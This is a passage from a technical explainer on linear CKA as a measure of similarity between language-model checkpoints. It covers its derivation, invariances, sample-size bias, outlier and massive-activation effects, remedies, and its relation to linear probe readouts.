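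Cortes and colleagues also checked how well each score correlated with the accuracy of learning algorithms that used different kernels. On one of their five datasets, the correlation was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without. If hidden states share a large offset, an uncentred score could be close to 1 even if the texts are arranged quite differently in the two representations.

The third step multiplies the two centred matrices entry by entry and adds up the products:

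HSIC(K, L) = sum over all pairs i, j of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (n − 1)²

This is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. It is large when pairs of texts with a high inner product at one checkpoint also have a high inner product at the other. In the example, it is 1,312 / 9, or about 146. If every hidden state at the second checkpoint were also doubled, HSIC would rise to about 583, although their arrangement would be the same.

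The last step removes this dependence on size:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

CKA is the cosine between the two centred matrices (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*). The calculation treats each matrix as a single vector with *n*² entries. In the example, the cosine is 1 because the two matrices are the same.

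Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues popularised CKA for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), but Robert and Escoufier had introduced the linear version in 1976 as the RV coefficient (*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, 2025). Kornblith and colleagues also tried a Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distance between two inputs and can give more weight to close neighbours. Its results were similar to those from ordinary inner products in most of their experiments, so they used the linear version by default.

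### The short linear form

With ordinary inner products, we can compute CKA without building the *n* by *n* matrices. The derivation uses the trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of a product stays the same if we move the last factor to the front. For centred *X* and *Y*:

sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖XᵀY‖²

Here ‖*M*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *M*. Applying the same step to all three HSIC terms gives the short form:

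CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of *XᵀY* is *n* times the covariance between one dimension at the first checkpoint and one dimension at the second. The numerator therefore adds up the squared covariances of all such pairs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if no dimension at one checkpoint covaries with any dimension at the other.

In the example, the second checkpoint is *Y* = [−*b*, 3*a*], so *XᵀY* has two nonzero entries, 36 and −4. Their squares add up to 1,312. The denominator is √1,312 × √1,312, which is also 1,312, so CKA is again 1.

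The two forms always give the same result, so the choice between them depends only on how much computation and memory they need. For 1,000 texts and a width of 4,096, the inner-product matrices have a million entries each, while *XᵀY* has nearly 17 million. For 100,000 tokens, an inner-product matrix has 10 billion entries, and the short form needs much less computation and memory.

### Changes that leave CKA at 1

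Three kinds of change to the hidden states have no effect on CKA:

- Rotation or reflection: the inner products of *XQ* are *XQQᵀXᵀ*, which equals *XXᵀ* because *QQᵀ* is the identity matrix.
- Uniform rescaling: multiplying every hidden state by the same number α multiplies every inner product by α², which cancels in the normalisation.
- Adding a constant vector: centring subtracts it again.

If we double the example's states after the quarter turn and then add (5, 5) to each, input 1 moves from (−1, 3) to (3, 11) and input 4 from (1, −3) to (7, −1). After all three changes, CKA between the new states and the original ones is still 1. Conversely, if two matrices of the same width have a CKA of exactly 1, some combination of these three changes turns one set of hidden states into the other.

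Rotating a transformer's representations or scaling them all by the same factor need not affect its behaviour, because the weights can compensate for a rotation and normalisation removes a common scale. Adding the same vector to every representation can affect behaviour, because later layers can respond to it. Steering usually adds such a vector, so CKA between the steered and unsteered states is 1 at the layer where a researcher adds it, even if the model then writes something completely different.

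### How variance determines the weights

CKA can also be written in terms of principal components. Let *uᵢ* be a unit vector with one entry per input, proportional to the inputs' positions along the *i*-th principal component of *X*, and let λᵢ be the corresponding eigenvalue of *XXᵀ*, which is *n* times the component's variance. Let *vⱼ* and μⱼ be the same quantities for *Y*. Kornblith and colleagues show that

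CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

The term (*uᵢ · vⱼ*)² is the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along component *i* of *X* and component *j* of *Y*. CKA computes this for every pair of components and weights each pair by the product of the two components' variances.

In the example, the first component is language, with an eigenvalue of 36, and the second is sentiment, with an eigenvalue of 4. If both keep their variance at the second checkpoint, the match for language gets a weight of 36 × 36 = 1,296 and the match for sentiment a weight of 4 × 4 = 16, so language accounts for almost 99% of the score, although it accounts for 90% of the variance.

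### Why not ignore every linear change?

The main alternative in 2019 was canonical correlation analysis. It finds a weight vector *w* for the first checkpoint and a weight vector *v* for the second that make the scores *Xw* and *Yv* as correlated as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each with scores uncorrelated with those of earlier pairs, until no dimensions remain. The mean canonical correlation is the average of the correlations across all pairs.

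For two matrices with *d* components each, the average of the squared correlations is Σᵢ Σⱼ (*uᵢ · vⱼ*)² / *d*. This is the eigenvalue form of CKA with the variances removed, so a component with a tiny variance counts as much as the one with the largest variance.

Canonical correlation is therefore unaffected by any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. This has some appeal because, if a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, a change to that matrix can compensate for any such map and keep the layer's output the same. A linear probe without a penalty can compensate in the same way.

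Kornblith and colleagues rejected invariance to invertible linear maps, partly because of a theorem about small samples. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, and the inputs' hidden states are linearly independent, then any measure with this invariance gives the same result for every such set of hidden states.

A linear map can send *n* independent vectors to any *n* chosen vectors, and it can be invertible if the chosen vectors are independent too. So *XA = Y* for some invertible matrix *A*. Applying *A* doesn't change the measure, so *X* and *Y* must have the same similarity to any third set of hidden states *Z*. With 1,000 texts and a width of 4,096, canonical correlation would be perfect between a trained checkpoint and a matrix of random numbers. Linear probes can fit random labels for the same reason.

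They also argued that the scale of a direction carries information. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns faster along directions in which the inputs vary more, so stretching a direction changes what a network learns. Rotating the inputs has no such effect if the initial weights are random with no preferred direction. Networks trained from different random starting points also end up with similar large principal components, which suggests these components aren't arbitrary.

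Normalisation is another reason to prefer rotations in transformers. Stretching one direction changes the lengths of some hidden states more than others, so the compensation that Ashkboos and colleagues describe would no longer be exact. This reason doesn't apply after the final normalisation. Park and colleagues showed that the ordinary inner product is arbitrary there, and CKA depends on it, so the CKA score at that point still depends on the researcher's choice of inner product.

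### Procrustes distance and a comparison on four inputs

Procrustes distance ignores rotations, as CKA does, but takes a more direct approach. It finds the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings *X* as close as possible to *Y* and measures the remaining gap:

squared distance = minimum of ‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions). Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first centre both matrices and rescale them so that ‖*X*‖ = ‖*Y*‖ = 1. The squared distance then ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 2. CKA's numerator uses the squares of the same singular values, so large components dominate it more than they dominate this distance.

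The next table compares *X* = [3*a*, *b*] with five possible second checkpoints. It uses a third pattern, *c* = (1, −1, −1, 1), which is uncorrelated with both language and sentiment.

| Second checkpoint | Change | Linear CKA | Mean canonical correlation | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−b, 3a] | Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| [a, b] | Language shrinks to the size of sentiment | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
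| [a, 3b] | Language and sentiment swap sizes | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| [3a, c] | A new pattern replaces sentiment | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| [3c, b] | A new pattern replaces language | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.80 |

Canonical correlation gives the last two checkpoints the same score, although one keeps the pattern with 90% of the variance and the other loses it. Kornblith and colleagues object to this. But CKA hardly changes when sentiment is lost in the fourth row, and it falls to 0.22 in the third row, although both concepts are still perfectly readable. A high or low CKA therefore doesn't show whether a probe for a particular concept would still work.

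### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues compared similarity measures on real networks in a case where the right answer was known. They trained ten copies of a small image network from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy according to the measure being tested, and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position.

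They later ran the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German. The part of the model they studied has 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent. The transformer results use the hidden state after each sublayer has added its output.

| Measure | Image networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
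| CKA with a Gaussian kernel of medium width | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |

Linear regression here predicts each dimension of one layer from all dimensions of the other and measures the share of variance explained. CKA also needs normalisation to work well, because linear HSIC, which lacks it, found the right layer in only 22.2% of cases in the image networks.

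The gap between 99.3% and 1.4% applies only to the small image networks. On transformers, every measure did much better than guessing, and canonical correlation beat linear CKA on the hidden states in the table. At three other points within each sublayer, linear CKA's accuracy ranged from 78.6% to 95.6%. Canonical correlation may have done better than on the image networks because the transformer test used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of dimensions, so the problem in the theorem didn't arise.

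CKA revealed one pattern in the transformers that canonical correlation missed. After a step that rescales each dimension separately, sublayers of the same type, attention or feed-forward, resembled each other more than they resembled sublayers of the other type. Canonical correlation is unaffected by such rescaling, so it can't detect a difference that depends on scale.

Ding and colleagues ran a related test on BERT, comparing two copies of the model with different random starting points and averaging the results over five such pairs. Measured by a variance-weighted form of canonical correlation, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own copy. Measured by CKA, it was closer to layer 7 of the other copy than to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own.

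They then asked whether each measure tracked a difference that a linear probe could detect. From all 12 layers of ten copies of BERT, they chose the layer with the best probe accuracy for sentiment as a reference. They compared each layer's distance from this reference with its loss of probe accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was highest for CKA, at 0.91, but only slightly lower for Procrustes distance, at 0.89. It was 0.83 for weighted canonical correlation.

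These tests all compare separately trained models or different layers, where the differences are large. They show that CKA can rank similarities sensibly, but not how much a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 between two checkpoints matters. Changing the number of texts or including a few extreme inputs can also change the score by that much.

### Choosing a reference checkpoint

Studies of training use CKA to compare each checkpoint with a reference checkpoint, using the same texts and the same layer. Each row of the activation matrix can represent a whole text or a single token. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), for example, stacks the activations at every token position in its evaluation texts into one matrix. The paper also notes that CKA summarises how similar two representations are without identifying which features they share.

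Researchers can choose the first, the previous or the last checkpoint as the reference, and each choice answers a different question.

| Reference | What the curve measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | How far the representation has moved from its starting point | It can level off while the representation keeps changing |
| Previous checkpoint | How much changes in each interval | Small changes can add up to a large one |
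| Last checkpoint | How close each layer is to its final state | It always ends at 1, wherever training happens to stop |

The first checkpoint is a natural reference for fine-tuning because it is the trained model that fine-tuning starts from. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compares the model after each pass through the fine-tuning data with the pretrained model, and *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compares several further-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with the original. In pretraining, the first checkpoint is untrained, so we learn little about what the model is becoming by measuring its distance from that checkpoint.

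In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) used CKA to compare selected checkpoints with the last one in five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran the final batch of training text through each checkpoint and compared the outputs that attention and feed-forward steps add to the hidden state, not the hidden state itself. CKA curves for the two can differ because a hidden state also contains everything that earlier layers have added.

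*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares each saved Pythia checkpoint with the next one. It measures the difference between their predictions, but CKA can be used to compare successive checkpoints in the same way. The values are comparable only if the intervals between checkpoints are equal. Pythia's intervals are much shorter early in training, so a dip in CKA could simply reflect a longer interval.

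Small changes between consecutive checkpoints are also hard to add up, because 1 − CKA isn't a true distance. The arccosine of CKA is one, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) notes, so the angle between the first and last checkpoints can't exceed the sum of the angles between consecutive checkpoints. A CKA of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8.1 degrees. Ten such steps in the same direction would add up to 81 degrees, or a CKA of only 0.15. If the changes cancelled out instead, the last checkpoint could have a CKA of 1 with the first. Computing CKA for every pair of checkpoints distinguishes these cases and needs no extra activations.

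## How sample size, outliers and dominant directions distort CKA

The CKA score between two checkpoints depends on more than what training changed. With too few texts, even unrelated hidden states get a high score. A few extreme hidden states can push the score towards 0 or 1, and similarities between the texts can raise it before the model has learned anything.

### Too few inputs

Suppose two activation matrices contain only independent random numbers. Their CKA should be close to 0, but it usually isn't. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation that Smilde and colleagues derived in 2008. For two matrices with *n* inputs and the same width *d*, it simplifies to

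CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

| Inputs | CKA of unrelated random data at width 4,096 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

The cause is the diagonal of the inner-product matrix, which contains each input's inner product with itself. If the random numbers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, each diagonal entry averages *d*, while the other entries average 0 with a variance of *d*. The entrywise products of the two matrices sum to *nd*² on average, all of it from the diagonals. The squared entries of either matrix sum to *nd*(*d* + *n* + 1) on average, and dividing the first average by the second gives the approximation. The diagonal entries don't measure how similar different inputs are, but they strongly affect the score until the off-diagonal entries greatly outnumber them.

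Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the bias. A common measure of this is the effective dimension, or participation ratio:

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the *i*-th principal component. *D* equals the width if all components have the same variance, and 1 if one component has all the variance. For normally distributed data, the same calculation as before gives a score of *D* / (*D* + *n* + 1) for unrelated data. With 1,000 texts and an effective dimension of 50, this score would be about 0.05 instead of 0.80.

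Researchers can measure the bias by shuffling the rows of one matrix and computing CKA again. Shuffling preserves the variances within each matrix, but the rows of the two matrices no longer match by text. The average score over all possible shuffles is exactly √(*D*₁*D*₂) / (*n* − 1), where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the effective dimensions of the two activation matrices. This baseline can change during training even if the texts stay the same. It rises if the hidden states spread over more directions, which may explain part of an increase in CKA.

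Murphy and colleagues tested CKA on random and shuffled data. They first compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns. The general form of the approximation gives about 0.07 at 10 columns, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000.

They then compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. The recordings came from fMRI, which measures blood flow in the brain, and MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Standard CKA was high even when random numbers replaced the recordings. With the real fMRI data, CKA was only slightly higher when the pictures were correctly matched than when they were shuffled, and with MEG there was no difference. Without the shuffled control, a researcher could have concluded that the networks and the brain represented the pictures similarly.

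Debiased CKA was about zero for the random and shuffled data, and slightly positive for the correctly matched fMRI data. It also reproduced a pattern from earlier research, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. It showed no match with the MEG data, though Murphy and colleagues think better preprocessing or more data might reveal one.

The debiased version uses an estimator of HSIC from 2007, which Kornblith and colleagues added to a later version of their paper. The calculation has three steps:

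1. Set the diagonals of both inner-product matrices to zero.
2. Centre each matrix. From every off-diagonal entry, subtract the row sum and the column sum, each divided by *n* − 2, then add the sum of the whole matrix divided by (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2). Leave the diagonal at zero.
3. Compute the cosine between the two resulting matrices, as in standard CKA.

The new divisors account for the missing diagonal, so each row and column still sums to zero after centring. The score can range from −1 to 1, and small negative values are normal for unrelated data.

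The debiased CKA estimator assumes that the inputs are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. A matrix of 10,000 tokens from 20 texts contains much less evidence than one with a single token from each of 10,000 texts, and debiasing doesn't correct for this.

### One extreme input

Adding more texts doesn't protect against outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens to linear CKA when some inputs move far away from the others. They start with a centred activation matrix and leave a fraction ρ of the inputs, the set *S*, in place. They move all the other inputs by a distance *c* in one direction. As *c* grows without limit, CKA between the original and the altered matrix approaches

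ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √D

Here *m* is the original mean of the inputs in *S*, the average is over the squared lengths of all original hidden states *x*, and *D* is the original effective dimension.

At very large distances, the altered inner-product matrix depends almost entirely on which of the two groups each input belongs to. The limit therefore measures how well the original arrangement matched this division. The factor ρ / (1 − ρ) is small if *S* contains few inputs. The middle factor compares the group's original distance from the overall mean with the typical distance of an input, so the limit is zero if the group was centred on that mean. The factor √*D* is larger when the original variance is spread over more directions, because any one direction then carries less weight relative to the division into groups.

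The theorem also covers a single outlier. Moving every input but one has the same effect as moving that one input the other way, because centring removes any shift that all inputs share. Suppose one of 1,000 inputs moves, its original squared length was average, and the effective dimension is 50. The limit is

1/999 × 1 × √50 ≈ 0.007

The other 999 inputs have exactly the same arrangement as before, but CKA is almost zero.

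This happens only if the input moves a long way. The next table uses the same example and assumes the input moves at right angles to all existing variation. Distances are in multiples of the typical (root-mean-square) length of a centred hidden state.

| Distance moved | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

An outlier present at both checkpoints raises CKA instead. Two unrelated arrangements of 1,000 inputs, each with an effective dimension of 50, have an average CKA of about 0.05. Moving the same input 30 typical lengths away in both raises it to about 0.98. Davari and colleagues describe such a case in large image networks, whose later layers all appeared highly similar. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues traced the similarity to a few dominant images with shared characteristics.

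Davari and colleagues also tested the theorem on a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images and moved those of a whole class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell towards zero, although one linear classifier could classify both sets with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single image also reduced CKA sharply, but only when they were moved much further.

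In another experiment, they trained the network further to produce particular CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all layers as similar as possible, and 85.4% after they made them as different as possible. They also made the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a sword, with accuracies of 85.3 to 85.7%. In the network with similar layers, training had moved some images of one class far from the rest. The theorem describes this kind of change, although the researchers hadn't specified how the network should change its scores.

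These results show that CKA can change greatly with little effect on accuracy, although networks with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes. They don't show how often such changes happen in ordinary training, because the researchers optimised the scores deliberately. Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not occur in many applications, but extreme hidden states do arise in language models without anyone trying to produce them.

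### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four early transformers with 768 dimensions. They computed cosines between the hidden states of 500,000 random pairs of tokens and measured how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine. In one late layer of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of it. They call a dimension "rogue" if its mean is far from zero and its variance is unusually high.

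Centring removes a dimension's large mean but not its high variance. Timkey and van Schijndel also looked at which dimensions determine whether one pair of tokens is more similar than another. When they removed one dimension from XLNet's final layer, cosines based on the other 767 explained less than 3% of the variation in the original cosines. In GPT-2's final layer, removing three dimensions reduced this share to 23%. These results are for cosines, but CKA gives high-variance dimensions even more weight.

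The rogue dimensions mostly responded to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two tokens in the first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 between tokens in other positions. Setting the rogue dimensions to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions. A similarity score for these layers could therefore depend mainly on dimensions that have little effect on the output.

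More recent models have at least two kinds of extreme values, which *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. Massive activations, which Sun and colleagues described in 2024, are values about 1,000 times the mean. A model typically has four or fewer, mostly in the middle layers, and they appear only at particular positions or tokens, such as punctuation marks. Outlier dimensions are less extreme but have large values for most inputs, and are most common in the last layer.

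Extreme values can concentrate nearly all the variance in one direction. For their study of word forms, Li and Subramani counted how many principal components were needed to explain 90% of the variance in each layer:

| Model | Width | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
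| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

In the middle layers of the first three models, one component is enough. The largest value in Qwen's middle layers is about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in the Llama model. Some of this difference may come from which tokens a study samples. If a model places a special marker before the text, the massive activation may occur at that marker, and a study that samples only the words would miss it.

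CKA weights components by their variance. If one component has 90% of the variance at two checkpoints and orders the inputs in the same way at both, CKA is therefore at least 0.98, however much the other components differ.

The first token of each text can produce a dominant direction by itself. In a model with a width of 4,096, one entry 1,000 times the usual size makes a hidden state about 16 times as long as the others. Suppose an activation matrix contains every token of 100 texts of 50 tokens each, and only the first tokens have this extreme entry. The first tokens make up 2% of the rows, but the difference between them and the other tokens accounts for about 83% of the variance. If the remaining variation has an effective dimension of 50, two checkpoints that share this pattern have a CKA above 0.99, even if all other tokens are arranged quite differently.

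CKA is below 0.2 if the pattern is present at only one of the two checkpoints and the first tokens weren't already unusual at the other. A curve that compares successive checkpoints would therefore fall sharply when the massive activation forms, then return to nearly 1 and stay there. This could look like a sudden reorganisation followed by stability, although the curve mostly reflects the change in the first token.

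Pooling doesn't always remove the problem of extreme states. With last-token pooling, the matrix still contains them if only some texts end in a punctuation mark that triggers them. If all texts end that way, the extreme value is nearly the same in every row, and centring removes most of it. With mean pooling, the first token's state has a weight of 1/50 in a 50-token text but 1/10 in a 10-token text, so if that state is extreme, the largest component may mainly reflect text length.

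### Similarity already present in the inputs

Hidden states can also have a high CKA because both networks preserve the similarities between their inputs. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. CKA was fairly high in the early layers, although the networks had learned very different filters.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things appear related. Two pictures with nearly the same pixels are likely to have similar hidden states in the early layers of almost any network.

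In one paper's main illustration, the first layers of two image networks had a CKA of 0.99 after their weights were scrambled with random noise. This was higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. The example used only 20 images, so finite-sample bias may have contributed to both scores.

Their correction starts with the matrix *K₀* of inner products between the inputs themselves. For a hidden-state matrix *K*, they find the multiple of *K₀* that fits it best and subtract it:

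K′ = K − αK₀, where α = (sum of KᵢⱼK₀ᵢⱼ) / (sum of K₀ᵢⱼ²)

They do the same for the other network, adjust both results so that they are valid inner-product matrices again, and compute CKA. The correction preserves CKA's invariance to rotation and uniform rescaling. In the example, it reduced the score to 0.43 for the scrambled networks and to 0.72 for the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, which reverses the order of the two scores.

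Cui and colleagues also tested the correction on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on 100 languages. They fine-tuned a separate copy to judge sentence similarity in each of English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, then compared each copy with the pretrained model on texts in its own language. They expected fine-tuning to change the model less for languages closer to English, the largest part of the pretraining data. They measured closeness by how hard it was for a classifier to distinguish each language from English.

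The rank correlation between this closeness and CKA was −0.23 without the correction and 0.72 with it. The corrected scores match the expectation much better, but the test covers only four languages, and the expectation may be wrong because fine-tuning on a distant language doesn't necessarily change a model more.

The correction matters most for comparisons between different sets of texts, because input similarity differs from set to set. Cui and colleagues expect corrected and standard CKA to lead to similar conclusions when the inputs stay the same, as they do when checkpoints are compared on a single set. The correction assumes that input similarity has a simple additive effect, which is less plausible in deeper layers. For language models, the researcher must also decide how to represent the input. Token embeddings are an obvious choice, but they change during training too.

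### What the remedies change

There is good reason to keep the dominant directions, since Kornblith and colleagues intended CKA to give them more weight. If a massive activation forms between two checkpoints, the hidden states have changed, and the CKA score should reflect that change.

Extreme values can also have a function. Macocco and colleagues link massive activations to a mechanism that reduces the influence of attention where it isn't useful. They also removed the outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by setting them to zero. Removing only 38 dimensions from Qwen-14B reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2%, and Pythia-12B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%. Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In most models, the outlier dimensions helped to predict common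 words such as "the", but removing them from OPT-13B and Gemma-9B had almost no effect.

High variance is therefore weak evidence that a direction matters to the model. The usual remedies reduce the influence of the dominant directions, but each also changes what CKA measures.

| Remedy | What CKA then compares | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop first tokens and punctuation | The arrangement of the remaining tokens | Misses real changes at the dropped tokens |
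| Rescale each hidden state to the same length | The directions of the hidden states | Misses changes in length |
| Standardise each dimension | Hidden states in which all dimensions have equal variance | Amplifies noise and depends on the coordinates |
| Remove the largest components | The variation in the remaining directions | May discard information the model uses |
| Subtract input similarity | How the model rearranges its inputs | Misses input structure that the model preserves |

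Dropping tokens is the easiest remedy to interpret, because the researcher knows exactly which inputs the score leaves out. The reason for rescaling each hidden state is that models with RMSNorm normalise the state before the next attention or feed-forward step, so being 16 times longer than usual gives a state no extra influence on that step. Its length still matters for the sum that passes to later layers.

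Standardising also removes CKA's invariance to rotation. In the earlier example with four inputs, language had three times the scale of sentiment, and standardising that matrix makes the two equal. But if we first rotate the hidden states by 45 degrees, both dimensions already have the same variance, so standardising leaves language at three times the scale of sentiment. CKA between the two standardised matrices is 0.78, even though the original matrices differ only by a rotation.

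Timkey and van Schijndel compared several remedies by checking whether cosines between words agreed with human similarity ratings. Standardising was the most reliable. Removing the seven largest components often helped, but it worked poorly in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, and the results depended heavily on the number removed. Agreement with human ratings is a reasonable test of whether a score reflects word meaning, but it doesn't show which remedy best measures change between checkpoints. Removing the largest components separately at each checkpoint may remove different information each time.

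### What a CKA report should state

Readers need the following information to judge whether any of these distortions could explain a CKA result:

- The inputs: which texts the researchers used, how many, and whether each row is a token or a whole text. For whole texts, the pooling rule matters too.
- The hidden states: the layer, its width, and whether the states come from before or after normalisation.
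- The estimator: standard or debiased CKA, with the score for shuffled rows as a baseline.
- The dominant directions: the largest component's share of the variance at each checkpoint, and which inputs are extreme along it.
- Any remedy: what the researchers removed or rescaled, with the scores before and after.
- The uncertainty: how much the score varies between random halves of the texts.

Comparing CKA scores before and after a remedy, such as excluding the first token of each text, can also help to locate a change. If CKA between two checkpoints is 0.20 with all tokens and 0.97 without the first tokens, most of the measured change involves the first tokens. If it is 0.99 with all tokens and 0.60 without the first tokens, the representations of the other tokens changed a lot, but the first tokens kept the overall score high.

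## When CKA and probes disagree about a change

Even with plenty of texts and no extreme hidden states, CKA can stay near 1 while a concept becomes unreadable, or fall sharply while every probe keeps working. This can happen because linear CKA is the average agreement between linear readouts of two representations over random labels, as Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*.

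### CKA as an average over random labels

A readout is a linear function that predicts a target from the hidden states, as a regression probe does. Let *X* be a centred activation matrix and *z* a list of targets, one for each of the *n* texts, such as 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights *w* that maximise

(z · Xw) / n − ½ w · Gw

The first term rewards scores that match the targets. The second is a penalty, and the matrix *G* determines what it penalises. The best weights are

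w = G⁻¹Xᵀz / n

If *G* is the covariance matrix plus λ*I*, this is ridge regression. CKA corresponds to a simpler choice, *G* = β*I*, which penalises only the size of the weights. The readout's scores for the *n* texts are then

Xw = XXᵀz / (nβ) = Kz / (nβ)

A readout fitted in the same way at a second checkpoint has the scores *Lz* / (*n*β). The inner product of the two lists of scores measures how well the readouts agree. Apart from a constant, it equals

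z · KLz = sum over all pairs i, j of zᵢzⱼ(KL)ᵢⱼ

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each label is 1 or −1. The product *zᵢzⱼ* is always 1 when *i* = *j* and averages 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal of *KL* contributes to the average agreement. That average is tr(*KL*), the numerator of CKA. We normalise it by dividing by the square root of the product of the two checkpoints' average agreements with themselves. The constants cancel, and the result is exactly linear CKA.

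These readouts are closely related to the difference of means. For labels of 1 and −1, *Xᵀz* adds up the hidden states in one class and subtracts those in the other. Because the hidden states are centred, this gives

Xᵀz = (2n₁n₀ / n)(m₁ − m₀)

where *n₁* and *n₀* are the numbers of texts in the two classes. So for any two-class label, the readout's direction is the difference of means.

CKA compares difference-of-means readouts, averaged over every possible way of dividing the texts into two groups. With 1,000 texts there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such labellings, and sentiment is only one of them. A typical random labelling has a correlation of about ±0.03 with sentiment. A concept affects the average only through the variance it contributes to the hidden states, so CKA gives no extra weight to concepts that matter to people or to the model.

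Harvey and colleagues also show that setting *G* to the covariance matrix, which penalises large scores instead of large weights, gives the mean squared canonical correlation. Adding λ*I* to the covariance matrix gives readouts between these two extremes. Unlike CKA, canonical correlation therefore compares readouts that can use a low-variance direction without being penalised for the large weights this requires. These results apply to linear regression, and they leave classifiers such as logistic regression to future work.

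### Deletion: CKA stays high but a concept disappears

The four-input example with language (*a*) and sentiment (*b*) shows that averaging can hide the loss of a concept. Suppose training changes the activation matrix from [3*a*, *b*] to [3*a*, 0]. Favourable and unfavourable texts in the same language then have identical hidden states, so no classifier can recover sentiment from them, yet CKA between the two checkpoints is 0.994.

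Four inputs have only 16 labellings, so we can list the agreement for all of them. The table leaves out the constant factor. The pattern *c* is (1, −1, −1, 1), which is uncorrelated with both language and sentiment.

| Labelling | Number of labellings | Agreement between the checkpoints | Agreement of the first checkpoint with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, or its reverse | 2 | 5,184 | 5,184 |
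| Sentiment, or its reverse | 2 | 0 | 64 |
| Pattern c, or its reverse | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One input against the other three | 8 | 1,296 | 1,312 |
| All inputs labelled the same | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 16 | 1,296 | 1,312 |

The agreement for sentiment falls to zero, but it was already small. The average agreement of the second checkpoint with itself is also 1,296, so CKA is 1,296 / √(1,312 × 1,296), or 0.994.

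In general, deleting a principal component that has a share *s* of the variance leaves CKA at

√(1 − s²D)

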